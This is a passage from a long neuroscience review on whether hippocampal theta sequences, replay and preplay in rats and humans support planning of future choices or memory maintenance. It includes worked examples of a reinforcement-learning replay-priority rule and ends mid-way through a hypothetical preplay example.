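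*Mental exploration of future choices during immobility theta oscillations* reports that the theta rhythm sometimes continues in bouts while a rat is standing still, and that the sequences within it favour the next choice in a working-memory task. Ripple events in the same animals also represented future locations, but they were rare and biased towards places the rats visited often, so ripples may be the wrong place to look for the next choice in such a task.

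### Theta sweeps down both arms

Theta sequences cover less ground than replay, so they are better suited to the next turn than to a whole route. In 2007 Adam Johnson and David Redish reported recordings from CA3 in rats on mazes built from T-junctions. As a rat decided which way to go, the decoded position swept ahead of it, first down one arm and then down the other. This also happened as rats recovered from an error. The sweeps ran ahead of the rat more often than behind it, which suggests that they represented places it might go rather than places it had just been. As *Hippocampal Sequences During Exploration* describes, the sweeps coincide with the looking back and forth that Tolman called vicarious trial and error. This made them the first neural activity that looked like the sampling of outcomes he had proposed.

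The sweeps also vary with the goal. *Hippocampal theta sequences reflect current goals* (Wikenheiser and Redish, 2015) found that sweeps reached further ahead when a rat set out for a distant goal than for a near one, and that their length predicted its destination. By the time the rat arrived, the sweeps were about the same length wherever it had started, so the initial difference seems to reflect where the rat was going. A sweep that merely extended the rat's current movement would not predict its destination, unless the rat also moved differently at the start of longer trips. A difference in speed could affect the result because sweeps lengthen as rats run faster.

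*Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus* (Kay, Chung and colleagues, 2020) reports sweeps towards both options in rats that were not visibly deliberating. The rats ran up the central arm of a forked maze, at speeds of up to about 50 centimetres a second, and had to choose left or right from memory. Some cells with fields in the left arm fired on every other theta cycle, and cells with fields in the right arm fired on the cycles in between. Kay and colleagues decoded the whole population and found 141 periods in which the represented arm switched on each of at least four successive cycles, or about eight times a second. Of these periods, 93 were unlikely to have arisen by chance. Many occurred while the rat was running fast without turning its head.

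Within a theta cycle, activity representing the arm the rat did not choose occurred mainly in the second half, as did activity representing the chosen arm. Theta sequences therefore kept their usual order, from the present position to places ahead, even when they depicted a path the rat did not then take. The decoded activity did not reliably predict which arm the rat would choose.

A rat that compares two arms has to represent the one it rejects, so activity depicting the rejected arm does not rule out planning. That activity is also hard to explain as a reflection of a decision already made or a side effect of preparing to turn.

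The alternation shows no sign that the rat was comparing the arms. To decide between them, it would have to assign a value to each and choose the better one, and Kay and colleagues recorded neither step. They also found cells that alternated between opposite directions of travel. In Nautilus' *In brain waves scientists see neurons juggle possible futures*, Kay points out that some cycles represented the rat turning back, an option it did not need to consider at that moment. Kay takes this as evidence that the cycle is a general way of relating the things the hippocampus can represent, not just a forecast of what comes next.

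Another explanation, which does not require planning, is that the sweeps alternate by default, as they do where a rat has no choice to make, and the shape of the maze makes them look like options. Grid cells in the entorhinal cortex, which supplies much of the input to the hippocampus, also produce sweeps to the left and right. Nakano and colleagues simulated straight sweeps of this kind that were unaffected by the walls and did not represent options. They then generated spikes from place cells with fields on or near a T-shaped maze. A standard decoder, which could only assign the activity to positions in the maze, turned these spikes into sweeps that ran down the left and right arms in turn.

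Kay and colleagues found that single cells skipped cycles more often when a rat was approaching the fork than when it was returning from it. This is consistent with deliberation, but default sweeps could also produce it, because a rat heading back down the stem has no arms branching ahead of it for the sweeps to cover.

### Sweeps that point to the goal

Recent work has found a second kind of sweep, which points to a remembered goal. *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) analysed recordings from five rats in the Honeycomb maze, a field of hexagonal platforms. A rat waits on one platform for about ten seconds until two neighbouring platforms rise, then steps onto one of them, and repeats this until it reaches an unmarked goal. Often neither platform leads straight to the goal, and the rat turns round while it waits, so the directions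 of the goal, the rat's movement and its head can differ.

Across 137,651 sweeps, sweep direction matched the direction of the goal most closely, the rat's direction of movement less closely, and its head direction only weakly. Some sweeps ran backwards through the rat's body when the goal was behind it. After the experimenters changed the goal, the sweeps pointed more to the new goal than to the old one. This is the clearest evidence that hippocampal activity tracks the current goal, since the rats were neither looking at the goal nor heading for it.

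However, the direction of the sweeps had no significant relation to where the rat moved or turned afterwards, which rules out motor preparation. A sweep that points straight across platforms the rat cannot use gives it a bearing to the food rather than a preview of a path. A rat could navigate fairly well by stepping each time onto whichever platform lay closer to that bearing. Such a rat has a goal and knows where it is, but it does not need to represent the states in between.

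*Goal-directed hippocampal theta sweeps during memory-guided navigation* reports a closer link with behaviour. Rats that had learned where to find water in an open space produced stereotyped sweeps that alternated between left and right, as well as sweeps that pointed to a goal and appeared only with learning. The goal-directed sweeps predicted the rat's upcoming path, and ripples preferentially replayed them. This result has the same difficulty as Pfeiffer and Foster's, because the rats could walk directly to the water, so a sweep towards the goal will coincide with the path there.

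Not every group finds these sweeps. *Spatial Learning Drives Rapid Goal Representation in Hippocampal Ripples* used a task with a fixed goal well and random wells, in which rats reached their best performance by the sixth trial. The goal quickly became prominent in ripples, but theta sequences did not become goal-oriented. Yu and colleagues, however, reanalysed Pfeiffer and Foster's recordings and found theta sweeps that favoured Home, about twice as strongly on trips Home as during random searches. Because the two tasks are so similar, the disagreement probably comes from how each group detects and measures sweeps.

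An animal may not need to learn a goal for its theta sweeps to point at it. In *Adaptive modulation of theta sweeps in the brain's navigation circuit* (Vollan, Schellenberger and colleagues, 2026), rats chased a moving target, and the sweeps tracked it although the rats had not learned where it would be. When a rat was still, the sweeps turned towards something before the rat did. Vollan and colleagues describe this as a mechanism similar to attention. In *New findings begin to resolve theta sweep debate*, Mesa (2026) reports that the target was food on a string and that the sweeps pointed at it even when the rat could not reach it.

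Attending to a place falls short of planning, although a planner may well need to do it. The researchers Mesa interviewed differ mainly in how much more than attention they think the sweeps involve. Redish thinks goal-oriented sweeps are some sort of planning signal. Edvard Moser, who worked on the study with the string, considers them a short-distance planning mechanism and says planning in general involves more than a sweep. Attention to something in view cannot fully explain the Honeycomb results, because nothing marked the goal.

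### Correct and mistaken choices

If the sequences guide choice, they should differ before correct and incorrect choices. In the Honeycomb maze, Yu and colleagues found that sweeps in the last five seconds of waiting pointed more consistently to the goal before correct steps than before incorrect ones. Rats made more mistakes far from the goal, but the difference remained after Yu and colleagues controlled for distance. The effect was modest and came from five animals. The two platforms the rat would choose between had not yet risen, so the sweeps cannot have been a comparison between them. They may instead reflect how well the rat remembered the goal at that moment, and a better memory would improve its choice however it chose.

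Zheng, Hwaun and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences differ during correct and error trials*, studied mistakes in a task with a delay. Four rats ran round a circular track and stopped at a marked place for food. After 30 seconds in a rest box, they ran again without the marker and had to stop at the same place. The food's location stayed the same throughout each session and changed for the next. As the rats approached their stopping place, place cell sequences covered a longer stretch of track in the same time on correct trials than on error trials.

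The same difference was present during the run with the marker, when the rat stopped at the right place whether or not it would later make a mistake. This suggests that something, perhaps a lapse of attention, was already wrong while the rat was taking in the location, before it had a choice to make. The effect is also very small, as whether the trial was correct accounted for only about 0.5% of the variation in how compressed the sequences were.

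Replay in the rest box came to favour paths that ended at the food, but only on correct trials. The sequences on error trials were just as orderly but lacked this bias. Zheng and colleagues found that the end of a replay on error trials barely predicted where the rat then stopped, whereas a rat that had planned to go to the wrong place should have replayed a path to it. Good replay of the goal is therefore associated with good performance, as one would expect if replay supports memory, but the errors do not look like the rat carrying out a mistaken plan.

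After a five-minute break, rats still chose the right place more often than chance, but theta sequences no longer differed between correct and error trials, and replay was no longer biased towards the food. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the memory may have moved to the cortex by then. If so, a rat can reach a remembered goal without the hippocampal sequences that earlier accompanied success.

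### Foresight in rats

Pfeiffer and Foster relate their findings to mental time travel, the ability to relive past events and imagine future ones. The psychologists Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis had argued since the 1990s that only humans have this ability. In 2013 Corballis changed his mind because of the recordings from rats. The human hippocampus is active when people imagine past or future events, and the rat hippocampus produces sequences that represent places where the animal is not, including paths it has not taken. Corballis concluded that mental time travel has roots far back in evolution.

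Suddendorf replied in the same journal that shared brain mechanisms do not show a shared ability. Some components of foresight may be old and widespread, but Suddendorf gave more weight to behaviour, and saw none in rats that required the human kind of imagination. Corballis answered that human imagination may be much richer in content than the rat's and still differ from it only in degree.

Corballis and Suddendorf were partly arguing about different things. Corballis was asking whether the rat's brain can generate a scene other than the present one, and the decoded sequences are good evidence that it can, at least for positions in space. Suddendorf was asking whether the animal imagines an event as lying in its own future. A sequence of places does not specify a time, so the same path through the arena could represent a trip the rat has made, a trip it will make or neither. Their earlier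 joint work had also stressed a stricter behavioural test of whether an animal acts now for a need it does not yet feel. A hungry rat that runs to chocolate within seconds of replaying the route does not pass this test. But a rat that fails it could still plan its route, which requires only representing where each path leads and choosing on that basis.

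## Replay that does not match the next choice

In most experiments where replay matched a rat's next route, the route led to a place where the rat had often found food. Replay of such a place could be a plan to go there or just reflect a strong memory. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to make the rat's next destination different from the places where it has been fed.

### An eight-armed maze with a moving goal

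Gillespie and colleagues designed their eight-armed maze for this purpose. Each trial began at a home port in a central box, where the rat got a little sweetened milk. One of two other ports in the box then lit up at random, and the rat had to hold its nose there for 2 to 20 seconds to earn more milk. Lights then came on in all eight arms, and the rat could enter one. Only the current goal arm gave milk. After the rat had collected 4 to 15 rewards there, the goal moved to another arm without warning, and the rat had to search for it.

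The wait gave the rat time to plan, and the random choice of port kept it from reaching the goal by a fixed series of movements. Loren Frank, the senior researcher, said in the Simons Foundation's *Hippocampal Replay* that he had expected the results to favour planning.

In each of the four rats, between 35% and 47% of ripples represented a part of the maze where the rat was not. Gillespie and colleagues counted how often those that occurred in the box before a choice represented each arm. By chance, each arm would get 12.5%. While the rats were searching for a new goal, the previous goal got about 20%, although they had not just come from it and were not about to enter it. The arm they had just visited appeared less often than chance. The arm they were about to enter appeared slightly more often than chance in two rats and no more often in the other two.

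The pattern hardly changed once the rats had found the new goal and were returning to it trial after trial, although rats still searching for the food may have had no destination to replay. They still replayed the previous goal arm more than any other. Replay of the current goal became consistently more common only after about five rewards there, and the number of rewards explained at most 3% of its variation from trial to trial. Rats stopped favouring an old goal within a few trials of finding it empty, but their replay of it peaked several trials after the food had gone and stayed high while they found and used at least two more goals.

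These are averages, and replay could still influence individual choices, so Gillespie and colleagues compared correct trials with trials on which a rat knew the goal but entered another arm. Two rats replayed the arm they were about to enter equally often before both kinds of trial, and the other two replayed it more before errors. A statistical model based on the number of replays of the next arm, the last arm, the current goal and the previous goal barely distinguished correct trials from errors. The researchers also found no link when they counted only the last replay before each choice, or only replays that ran outwards from the box. Rats replayed the previous goal no more or less often before visiting that arm than before visiting any other, so this replay did not act as a warning.

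This is strong evidence that replay did not guide the next choice in this task, because the main results held in each rat separately. It does not rule out planning by other means. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that the rat plans during theta sequences, using memories that replay has maintained.

### Unwanted, untried and feared places

In 2019 Carey, Tanaka and van der Meer reported that rats' replay shifted towards the arm of a T-maze that they chose less often. One arm had food and the other had water, and the rats were hungry one day and thirsty the next. They mostly chose whatever they lacked, and the content of their replay did not predict individual choices. Gillespie and colleagues explain the shift as maintaining a memory that the rat has not used lately. That explanation fits replay late in the day, but not the bias already present before the day's first run, because the rat had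 visited the unwanted arm most the day before.

Replay can also depict a good route long before the animal adopts it. Igata, Ikegaya and Sasaki (2020), in *Prioritized experience replays on a hippocampal predictive map for learning*, trained rats to run from a start to a goal by way of a checkpoint with chocolate milk, then moved the checkpoint. At first the rats ran the old route to the goal and doubled back to the new checkpoint. They took 26 trials on average to settle on the efficient route, which went to the new checkpoint first. In the last third of this learning period, their hippocampal bursts came to represent the direct path from the start to the new checkpoint more often than any other path, although the rats had seldom run it. Bursts representing this path began to increase about 16 trials before the rats settled on the efficient route (standard deviation nearly 20 trials).

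Only 28% of these bursts traced a path in order, but those that did showed a similar trend. The delay of 16 trials makes it unlikely that the rat was planning its next run, and suggests that it was working out something it would use later.

Igata and colleagues also interrupted ripples with an electrical pulse while other rats learned the new route. These rats found the efficient route as quickly as controls, but after first trying it they switched between routes more often. Ripples therefore seemed to help rats settle on a route more than find one. But the experiment divided 12 rats among three groups, so it could easily have missed a modest delay in finding the route.

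The result that looks most like planning comes from a 2017 fear study by Wu, Haggerty, Kemere and Ji. According to *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays*, rats explored a track that was half light and half dark, then received two mild foot shocks in a zone at the dark end. When later allowed to explore freely again, they tended to stay in the light half. At the boundary, their place cells produced forward replay from where they stood into the shock zone, and they then avoided it. Replay of a destination usually suggests that the rat will go there, but here the rat stayed away, as one would expect if it had used the expected outcome to choose. Alternatively, the sight of the dark half may have revived a fear memory that triggered both the replay and the retreat.

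### Replay as memory maintenance

One explanation for these mismatches is that replay maintains memories. New experiences can overwrite old memories, and memories of places the animal has not visited for a while are most at risk. Replaying such a memory would strengthen the connections that store it. This would explain why Gillespie and colleagues' rats replayed old goals. It would also explain why, during searches, the rats replayed arms more often when they had not entered them for more than five trials than when they had entered them in the last one or two. That comparison used only arms that had not been a goal in the session, so past reward could not explain the difference.

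Waking replay may also select memories for later storage. Huelin Gorriz, Takigawa and Bendor (2023), in *The role of experience in prioritizing hippocampal replay*, had rats run on two tracks that differed in familiarity or in the number of laps. The rats' sleep replay favoured the track with more laps and the less familiar track. The total number of replays while a rat was awake on a track predicted how much it replayed that track in sleep. *Awake replay* (2025), a review of the rodent work, finds only marginal evidence that waking replay supports immediate decisions. It favours two other functions: marking memories for consolidation during sleep and learning from imagined experience for later use.

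A memory account also has to explain why reward affects replay so strongly. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* presents a model that stores no values. Rewarding, painful or new events form stronger links with their context when they happen, so the same context later reactivates them more easily. In this model, a rat replays an old goal because it remembers the food well, whether or not the food is still there.

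### Replay as value learning

The rival account is that replay updates the values an animal will use later. Mattar and Daw proposed the most influential version in 2018. They assume that replaying a step (an action taken at a place) recalculates its stored value, and they ask which step would most improve the animal's future rewards. The priority of replaying action a at place s is:

Priority(s, a) = Gain(s, a) × Need(s)

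Gain is the extra reward the animal can expect each time it visits s because the replay has changed how it chooses there:

Gain(s, a) = Σ [π′(b | s) − π(b | s)] × Q′(s, b)

The sum covers every action b available at s. π and π′ are the probabilities of choosing b before and after the replay, and Q′ is the value of b after the replay. Need is the successor representation's entry for s, which is the expected discounted number of visits to s from the animal's current position.

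A maze with four places illustrates the rule. From the start, a rat can go to a near room or to a junction. From the junction, it can go to the near room or to a far room, and the run ends when it enters either room. The near room has food worth 2, and the far room has been empty. Each further step of delay halves the value of a reward, so going from the start to the near room is worth 2 and going to the junction is worth 1. At each fork, the rat takes the option with the higher stored value three times out of four.

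The experimenter now carries the rat to the far room, lets it find food worth 8 there, and returns it to the start. The rat knows about the food but has not yet changed any stored values. The start has a need of 1 because the rat is already there. The junction is one step away and the rat goes there a quarter of the time, so the junction's need is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8.

| Step the rat could replay | Gain | Need | Priority |
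|---|---|---|---|
| Start to near room | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Start to junction | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Junction to near room | 0 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Junction to far room | 3 | 1/8 | 3/8 |

Replaying the last step has a gain of 3 because it raises the step's value from 0 to 8. The rat's chance of turning to the far room rises from 1/4 to 3/4, and its chance of turning to the near room falls by the same amount, so the gain is 1/2 × 8 − 1/2 × 2 = 3. The other three steps have no gain because recalculating them would not change their values.

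After this replay, the step from the start to the junction is worth half of 8, or 4, but its stored value is still 1. Replaying that step has a gain of 1/2 × 4 − 1/2 × 2 = 1 and a need of 1, so the rat replays it next. The rat has then replayed the route backwards from the food, and no further replay would help. It will usually run to the far room, and it can do so from stored values without representing the food again.

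Whether replay that informs a choice counts as planning depends on when it happens. If it happens just before the rat runs, the rat chooses by representing future states, but if it happens an hour earlier, the rat is using model-based knowledge to prepare a model-free choice.

The rule fits several findings. Igata and colleagues' rats replayed the paths to the new checkpoint more than the path from there to the goal, although the goal gave ten times as much milk. The goal's value had not changed, so there was less to gain from replaying the path to it. *The content of hippocampal “replay”* reports that larger rewards increase the number of reverse replays but not of forward ones, as expected if reverse replay passes information about a reward back along the path. In *Spatial localization of hippocampal replay requires dopamine signaling*, this bias towards the larger reward disappeared in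 new environments when the experimenters silenced midbrain dopamine cells, which are widely thought to signal errors in predicted reward.

Replay of old goals is harder to explain. Suppose the far room in the example becomes empty again and the experimenter shows this to the rat. Replaying the step into the room has a gain of 1, because the rat will then turn there less often. That replay lowers the stored value to 0, so a second replay gains nothing. If each replay changes the value only partly, the rat will need several, but the replays should stop once its behaviour has adjusted. In Gillespie and colleagues' experiment, the rats adjusted within a few trials but kept replaying the old goal long afterwards. The researchers conclude that replay is unlikely to make the value updates that drive behaviour.

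This does not rule out value learning elsewhere in the brain. *Post-learning replay of hippocampal-striatal activity is biased by reward-prediction signals* (2025) examined joint reactivation of the hippocampus and the striatum, a region involved in learning the values of actions. It suggests, as one interpretation, that reactivation across the two regions reinforces values the rat has already learned, while reactivation within the striatum corrects them.

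The brain also does not have to calculate gain to behave roughly as the rule predicts. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* (Diekmann and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that selects each replayed step by how strongly the animal has experienced it and how close it is to the step just replayed, and suppresses steps that were replayed recently. Simulated animals trained this way learn almost as well as with Mattar and Daw's rule. Replay that looks optimised for later reward may therefore result from simple properties of memory.

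### Replay that supports exploration

Mattar and Daw assumed that the animal already knows its environment. A rat that doesn't may benefit from considering places that seem slightly worse than the best one it knows, because it could be wrong about them. Antonov and Dayan (2025) extend the rule to this case in *Exploring replay* by treating the animal's beliefs as part of its state. A replayed step can then lead to a new belief as well as a new place.

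The main example is a choice between two levers. One is known to give a reward 51% of the time. The other has an expected rate of 50%, but the animal is very unsure of that estimate. The original rule gives the known lever the higher gain, while the extended rule favours the uncertain one.

An animal can do better by first choosing the option that looks slightly worse, because it may learn something useful from it. Suppose it has two pulls to divide between a lever known to pay out 51% of the time and an uncertain lever whose payout rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Pulling the known lever twice gives 1.02 rewards on average. If the animal tries the uncertain lever first, it expects 0.5 rewards from that pull. Half the time it wins, raises its estimate of that lever's payout rate to 2/3, and pulls it again. Otherwise it switches to the known lever. The expected total is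 0.5 + 1/2 × 0.67 + 1/2 × 0.51, or about 1.09.

Exploration could explain why Gillespie and colleagues' rats replayed neglected arms while searching, since the new goal might be in one of them, but it does not explain why they replayed old goals. The experimenters picked each new goal from arms that had not yet served as goals in that session, so an old goal was one of the least promising places to look, at least for a rat that had noticed the pattern. Antonov and Dayan point out that animals can also become uncertain by forgetting, which would give replay of familiar places some value again. Once forgetting is included, the value learning and memory maintenance accounts make similar predictions.

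### Did the rats need to plan?

Researchers who think replay supports planning can reply that Gillespie and colleagues' rats did not need to plan. The rats had practised for weeks in a maze where every arm was one turn away from the box. A rat could do well with eight stored values, one for each arm, and a memory of which arms it had recently found empty. If replay supports planning only when stored values are out of date, we would not expect it to predict choices in this maze.

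The best recent evidence for this reply comes from Tong, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Long‐Term Memory Updating Parallels Altered Awake and Sleep Hippocampal Replays*. Their rats chose freely between the arms of a T-maze. One arm always gave sugar water for four seconds, while the other gave it for two seconds at first and later for eight. After the change, the rats had no clear preference for a day or two, then switched to the improved arm. On the last day before the switch, replay at the start of the maze matched the next choice on 65.7% of trials. The match was no better than chance while the old preference lasted (50.6%) or on the first day of the new one (53.1%).

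A planner would have most reason to plan at this point, but the 65.7% comes from only 70 trials in six rats, and Tong and colleagues compared each period with chance but not with the other periods. The rats' sleep replay also shifted towards the larger reward on the day of indecision, so memory updating was under way at the same time.

The argument from easy tasks also weakens the main evidence for planning. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* repeated Pfeiffer and Foster's task in rats with the hippocampus silenced by a drug. These rats were slightly slower to learn where the day's Home well was, but they eventually took paths as short as those of untreated rats. Rats can therefore make the trip Home without the hippocampal replay that normally precedes it.

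Another reply is that a deliberating rat also replays the options it rejects. Gillespie and colleagues answer that many trials included no replay of the chosen arm, and that old goals and other arms of no immediate use were replayed more often. For replay to guide the choice, some other brain region would have to pick out the relevant replays and ignore the rest. They know of no evidence for such a filter but do not rule it out. They also cite Shin, Tang and colleagues, who found that hippocampal replay alone did not predict the next path, but that the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex were better coordinated when the replay showed that path.

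Brad Pfeiffer and György Buzsáki told the Simons Foundation that what replay does may depend on the task. Buzsáki added that a minor change in an experiment can change hippocampal activity enormously.

### Can the planning hypothesis be wrong?

Replay of the chosen arm can be read as a plan to go there, replay of the rejected arm as deliberation, and replay of a feared place as a plan to avoid it. If all three readings are allowed, no recording could count against the planning hypothesis unless it specifies how each replay should affect behaviour. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* does this by proposing that the effect of forward replay on choice depends on whether the replayed path leads to a good or a bad outcome. Replay of a place with food should make the rat more likely to go there, and replay of an empty or dangerous place should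 make it less likely. Several of the experiments can test this.

| What the rat replays | What planning predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Current goal (Gillespie and colleagues) | More such replay before correct choices | No difference in three rats; more before errors in one |
| Previous goal, now empty (Gillespie and colleagues) | Fewer visits to it | No difference |
| Arm with the unwanted food or water (Carey and colleagues) | Fewer visits to it on that trial | No link with individual choices |
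| Shock zone (Wu, Haggerty and colleagues) | Avoidance | Avoidance |
| One arm of a T-maze while preferences change (Tong and colleagues) | More visits to it | Match on 65.7% of trials |

The hypothesis that replay informs choice is therefore falsifiable, and its predictions failed in well-practised tasks. They were more accurate when something important had recently changed and the animal was still revising its expectations. This favours the narrower claim that replay informs choice mainly during such revisions. Gillespie and colleagues' results count somewhat against even that claim, because the goal in their task moved repeatedly and replay did not predict choices soon after a rat found the new location. But the rats had experienced many such moves and may have learned a routine for dealing with them.

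The memory maintenance hypothesis is also flexible. Gillespie and colleagues use it to explain replay of places that are often rewarded and of places the rat has neglected. They extend it to places the rat has seen but never been able to enter, which they treat as an extreme case of not having visited lately. It does predict that a rat will seldom replay the arm it has just left, and their rats did avoid replaying that arm. However, the self-avoidance that Mallory and colleagues reported in 2025 could produce the same result without memory maintenance. Mallory and colleagues also found that the content of replay is organised over several timescales, so an experiment that pools all the replays from a pause may mix events that differ in content and perhaps in function.

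### Human replay before a choice and after feedback

Researchers have looked for planning and memory maintenance in people at different moments of one task. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, used magnetoencephalography, which measures, from outside the head, the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. They trained a decoder to recognise the pattern that each of 12 pictures evoked in a person's brain. They then looked for moments when the pattern for one picture followed the pattern for another at a fixed delay, in the order of a path the person had learned.

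The 24 participants moved between two separate "worlds" that came up in random order. Each world had two paths of three pictures, and each path ended in a score that drifted over time. Each world also had two starting screens, which offered different shapes to choose from but led to the same two paths. A participant who got a high score from one screen and next saw the other could use that score only by knowing that both screens led to the same paths. Participants used it equally well from either screen, as model-based choice predicts.

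Before a choice, forward replay of the current world's paths was stronger when the starting screen had changed since the last visit to that world, when knowledge of the paths was most useful. Replay increased for both the path the person then chose and the one they rejected. Wimmer and colleagues found backward replay of the other world's paths after the score appeared, and it was stronger the less often that world had come up recently. When the other world then returned, people whose replay of it had just been strong made choices that followed its scores more closely.

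This is the best evidence that replay serves both functions, because each effect was specific to its own period. It is weaker evidence that the forward replay determined the choice. Participants made a single choice at the start of each path, so they could have stored one value per path without going through the pictures, as Wimmer and colleagues acknowledge. Their measure also averages over several seconds, and magnetoencephalography locates activity poorly in structures as deep as the hippocampus.

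People may also do some of their planning well before they face a choice. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* links replay during rest to people's later success in revising their choices. Wimmer and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment with only one environment, in which replay after feedback was linked to updating the values of other starting points. They found no sign of this in their own task, where participants could not predict which environment would come next and so had less reason to prepare.

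The separation in time does not fully hold in rats. Gillespie and colleagues' rats replayed old goals both while they waited to choose and while they drank at the new goal afterwards. A replay just before a rat's choice may therefore have nothing to do with that choice.

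## Preplay of places not yet visited

Memory can explain why a rat replays an old goal, but not why its hippocampus would trace a path it has never taken. Preplay therefore looks like strong evidence that the hippocampus simulates the future, but its strength depends on what the animal knew at the time, which varies greatly across the findings called preplay.

In the strictest sense, preplay is a sequence that occurs before the animal has any experience of a track and later matches the order of its place fields there. Other researchers use the word for sequences representing a part of a maze that the animal has seen but not entered. It can also mean any forward sequence before a run, even on a familiar track. *Spontaneous Neural Dynamics and Multi-scale Network Organization* defines preplay as a repeated spike sequence before locomotion, and *A hidden Markov model for decoding and the analysis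 of replay* uses the word similarly. *Reactivation, Replay, and Preplay* proposes the neutral term "offline sequential activity" for sequences that may or may not repeat an experience.

An animal can plan a route along a familiar track, or along an arm it has never entered if it can see food there, but not along a track it has never encountered. Hippocampal sequences recorded before any contact with a track therefore bear on planning only indirectly, as evidence of activity the hippocampus could later use in planning.

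### Sequences before any experience of a track

The idea that the hippocampus holds sequences in advance comes from Dragoi and Tonegawa (2010), in *Preplay of future place cell sequences by hippocampal cellular assemblies*. In one experiment, three mice ran back and forth on a familiar straight track while a barrier closed off a second arm. The experimenters then removed the barrier, and the mice explored the new arm, which formed an L with the old track. Dragoi and Tonegawa looked for the order of the new arm's place fields in bursts from earlier rests on the familiar track. Of the bursts with at least four of the relevant cells, 14.2% matched, forwards or backwards, and they put the chance level at 3.2%.

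Most of these bursts do not appear to have been replays of the familiar track. Of the 75 that matched the new arm, 54 had no significant correlation with the familiar track, and another 12 matched the new arm better than they matched it. Some of the cells had been silent while the mice ran on the familiar track. Dragoi and Tonegawa found 24 cases in which three such cells fired in a burst, and in 16 of them the order matched the new arm exactly. One would expect eight by chance, because three cells can fire in six orders and two of those count as a match, one in each direction.

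The second experiment used no familiar track. Four mice that had never been on a straight track slept and rested in a box with walls too high for them to see the track they were about to run on. Even so, 16.1% of their bursts matched the order of place fields on their first run, and the effect appeared in every mouse. The sequences were short, with a median of six cells, and the recordings were small, with 10 to 26 cells per mouse.

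Dragoi and Tonegawa infer that connections in the hippocampus already link cells into assemblies that tend to fire in a certain order. These assemblies fire spontaneously at rest, and when the mouse enters a new track, some of them provide the place cell sequence for that track. This could speed up learning, because the mouse would not have to build every sequence from nothing.

### The dispute over whether these sequences exist

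In 2015 Silva, Feng and Foster reported that they could not find such sequences. They recorded hundreds of place cells while rats explored several new tracks. The rats' hippocampus produced many bursts in the sleep before the first run, but the order of firing had no relation to the later place fields. The same was true when they kept only 15 cells at a time, about as many as Dragoi and Tonegawa had per mouse. Across 8,310 bursts, the median strength of the correlation was 0.35, compared with 0.36 when they scrambled the place fields.

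Silva, Feng and Foster also gave rats a drug that blocks NMDA receptors, which synapses need in order to strengthen with experience. The drugged rats still had place cells, and a decoder could still locate a running rat better than chance. But bursts that traced a path along the new tracks did not develop. If the cells' firing order had existed before the rats ran on the tracks, blocking learning should not have prevented it from appearing.

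Dragoi and Tonegawa had attributed earlier failures to find preplay to small samples and to methods that compared cells only in pairs. Neither explanation fits Silva, Feng and Foster's result. Wu and Wei's results suggest that the choice of shuffle test may explain part of the disagreement in the wider literature.

Grosmark and Buzsáki (2016), in *Diversity in neural firing dynamics supports both rigid and learned hippocampal sequences*, take a position between the two. They found that fast-firing cells, which are not very selective for place, changed little from sleep to exploration and back to sleep. Slow-firing cells became much more selective as the rats explored, and participated more in ripples afterwards. On this view, the sequence for a new track is partly pre-existing and partly learned, so the amount of preplay a laboratory finds may depend on which cells it records.

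### Short pieces that combine into longer sequences

Dragoi's later work has moved from whole ready-made sequences towards smaller parts. *Hippocampal Generative Processes During Sleep Support Rapid Learning of New Associations* (Dragoi, 2026) describes "tuplets", groups of two to four neurons that fire in the same order much more often than expected by chance. Dragoi compares tuplets to words, and describes the hippocampus as combining them into longer sequences for new experiences and then modifying them through learning.

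The most direct test of this idea is Zhou, Sibille and Dragoi (2025), *Generative emergence of non-local representations in the hippocampus*. After rats had come to know a square maze well and then slept, a U-shaped detour replaced the middle of one side. Theta sequences along the detour appeared within the first lap or two, before the rats replayed it while awake, so waking replay could not have assembled them. Zhou and colleagues then used the bursts from the earlier sleep that matched the detour to calculate how likely each cell was to fire after each other cell. These probabilities predicted the order of firing in 14.34% of theta cycles on the first two laps, compared with 5% expected by chance. Runs of two or three cells from the sleep bursts also recurred in the theta sequences more often than expected by chance.

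Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the word "predicted" needs qualification, because they could pick out the matching sleep bursts only by using the place fields that the rats later formed on the detour. Bursts that did not match had no significant predictive power. The result therefore shows that some of the earlier activity was compatible with the later sequences, but nobody could have used the sleep recording to foretell them. Zhou and colleagues also identified preplay by comparison with shuffled time windows, the most lenient of the tests that Wu and Wei tried.

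One objection to preplay studies is that the animals were not really naive, because a rat in an ordinary cage has already walked along straight walls and turned right-angled corners. Farooq and Dragoi (2024) addressed this in *Experience of Euclidean geometry sculpts the development and dynamics of rodent hippocampal sequential cell assemblies* by raising rats from birth inside translucent spheres. At 24 days old, five of these rats ran on a straight track for the first time. Their sleep beforehand contained sequences that matched the track, though fewer than in five cage-reared rats. Experience of straight edges therefore seems to increase the number of such sequences but not to be their only source.

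Sequences may also change once an animal has learned something new. In *Offline generative network reconfiguration guides insight-like accelerated learning by assimilation into schema*, Bhattarai and Dragoi (2026) taught rats over several weeks which of six flavours went with which place, then introduced new flavours at the same places. According to Dragoi, the rats did poorly at first but improved straight after an hour of sleep or rest, during which new links between flavours and places formed in hippocampal activity. Electrical stimulation that blocked this activity impaired the rapid learning. The result supports the idea that the hippocampus recombines existing knowledge while the animal rests. But the rats had already encountered the new flavours and knew the places, so the result is not evidence of preplay.

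### How a sequence can match the future without representing it

Suppose preplay before experience is real. It still would not follow that the animal represents the future, as a simple example shows.

In a hypothetical example, six cells in a rat's hippocampus are already connected in a way that lets them fire in 20 different orders. While the rat rests in a closed box for an hour, its hippocampus produces 1,000 bursts, 50 in each order. The experimenter then tosses a coin to choose between track A and track B, neither of which the rat has seen. If the rat runs on track A, the first landmarks happen to trigger order 7, and the six cells form place fields along the track in that order. On track B, the landmarks would trigger order 12.

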